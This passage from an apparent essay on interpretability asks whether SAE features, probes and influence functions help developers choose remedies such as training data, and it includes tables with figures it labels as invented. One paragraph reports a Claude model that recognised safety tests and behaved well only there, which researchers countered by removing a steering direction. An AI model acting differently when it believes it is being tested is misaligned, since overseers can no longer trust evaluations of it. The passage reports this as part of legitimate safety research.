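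| Training tokens | Same feature, BatchTopK SAE | Same feature, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have thought them interchangeable, but more than half of their features had no close match. In one loosely matched pair of features, one responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

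These percentages may even be too high for independently trained SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both started from the same random weights. They also cite evidence that SAEs with different starting points learn different features but cover similar regions of activation space. If so, a remedy that acts on a group of related features is safer than one that depends on a single feature, and repeating the diagnosis with a second SAE is an easy precaution.

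### Methods that need no named features

Even when a feature is reliable, simpler tools may work better. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a similar experience with SAEs in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says SAEs are quite good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, SAEs do worse than linear probes and steering vectors made by subtracting one set of activations from another.

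His example of a useful result is Anthropic's work on a Claude model that behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. The researchers subtracted the activations for prompts about real users from those for prompts about tests, and removed the resulting direction. The model then seemed less aware of being tested, so the tests became informative again. The researchers were still acting on an internal feature, but they found it without an SAE or any detailed account of how the model works.

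This division of labour fits the evidence on preference data, where SAE features drew attention to flattery in nonsense physics, which an ordinary test could then measure. It also means that a fair comparison depends on the stage of the work. Judging SAEs only on concepts already named ignores their use in finding new ones, which may be what they do best.

The simplest way to choose training data without a feature-level explanation is to collect more examples like the ones the network gets wrong. This doesn't require anyone to describe what the errors have in common, which people often failed to do in the previous section. Another option is to use influence functions, which score the effect of every training example. The method that traced induction heads to their training data was similar, but it looked only at the weights of one head. Ordinary influence functions use the whole network and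 don't identify any feature.

Orgad and colleagues report that Agia and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations in robot training data, and matched or exceeded the best previous results with only 33% of the data. Orgad and colleagues reasonably count this as a success for interpretability, because the method explains a model's behaviour by its training examples. But a developer choosing data could use this method instead of feature-level explanations. It also needs a matched control, because training on a random third of the demonstrations might have produced much of the same result.

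### A test that could settle a case

A developer can find out whether a diagnosis caused an improvement by recording predictions before trying any remedy, then trying several remedies with the same resources for each. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a classifier does badly on household photographs. Probes and interventions suggest that it represents wicker but doesn't use it to recognise furniture, so the recommended fix is to add photographs of wicker furniture to the training data. The developer sets a budget for labelling and computing and compares five ways to spend it. One is to enlarge the network. The other four each add a different kind of photograph: wicker furniture, scenes similar to the network's errors, furniture picked at random, and a material the network already uses correctly. The last is based on a sham diagnosis, which is as specific as the original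 but targets a fault the network doesn't have.

Someone who has read the features forecasts the gain from each remedy. A second forecast uses error curves, which treat all new photographs alike. The comparison is needed because a forecast can be accurate even if the features contribute nothing to it, and the $R^2$ of 0.9 for preference data did not rule that out. The developer then trains five networks per remedy with different random seeds and tests them on a collection that was not used in the diagnosis or the training.

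| Remedy (invented figures) | Forecast from features | Forecast from error curves | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker furniture | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Scenes similar to errors | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Random furniture | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Material already used correctly | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Larger network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Adding wicker photographs raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and adding random furniture photographs raised it by 2.8, so at most 2.2 points come from knowing what to photograph. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of a difference between two remedies, with five seeds each, is $0.7\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.44. The 2.2-point difference is five times that, so choosing photographs with the diagnosis worked better than choosing them without it.

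The feature-based remedy's lead over photographs chosen from errors is only 0.4 points, less than one standard error. The developer would need about 25 networks per remedy to reduce the standard error to 0.2. Choosing photographs from the errors would make more sense unless reading the features takes very little effort.

The forecasts were also mixed. Those based on features correctly ranked the wicker photographs first, the error-based photographs second and the larger network last, which is what a developer needs to know to choose between them. But they were off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the error curves, because they underestimated how much any new photographs would help. A developer could use the error curve to decide whether to buy photographs, then use the features to decide which ones.

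The developer should also measure accuracy on other tasks, since a remedy that improves sofa recognition may make the network worse at them. They should repeat the test on a second network with a different fault, such as one that uses wicker correctly but relies on carpet to recognise sofas, and apply both remedies to both networks.

| Gain (invented figures) | Wicker furniture | Sofas on bare floors |
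|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores wicker | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Network that relies on carpet | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Here each network gains about twice as much from the remedy for its own fault as from the remedy for the other's. This is hard to explain by regularisation, better photographs or a lucky choice of subject, since these would help both networks alike. If both networks had gained most from the wicker photographs, the developer would have found a good set of photographs, as the feature-coverage study seems to have done, but would not have learned why either network was failing.
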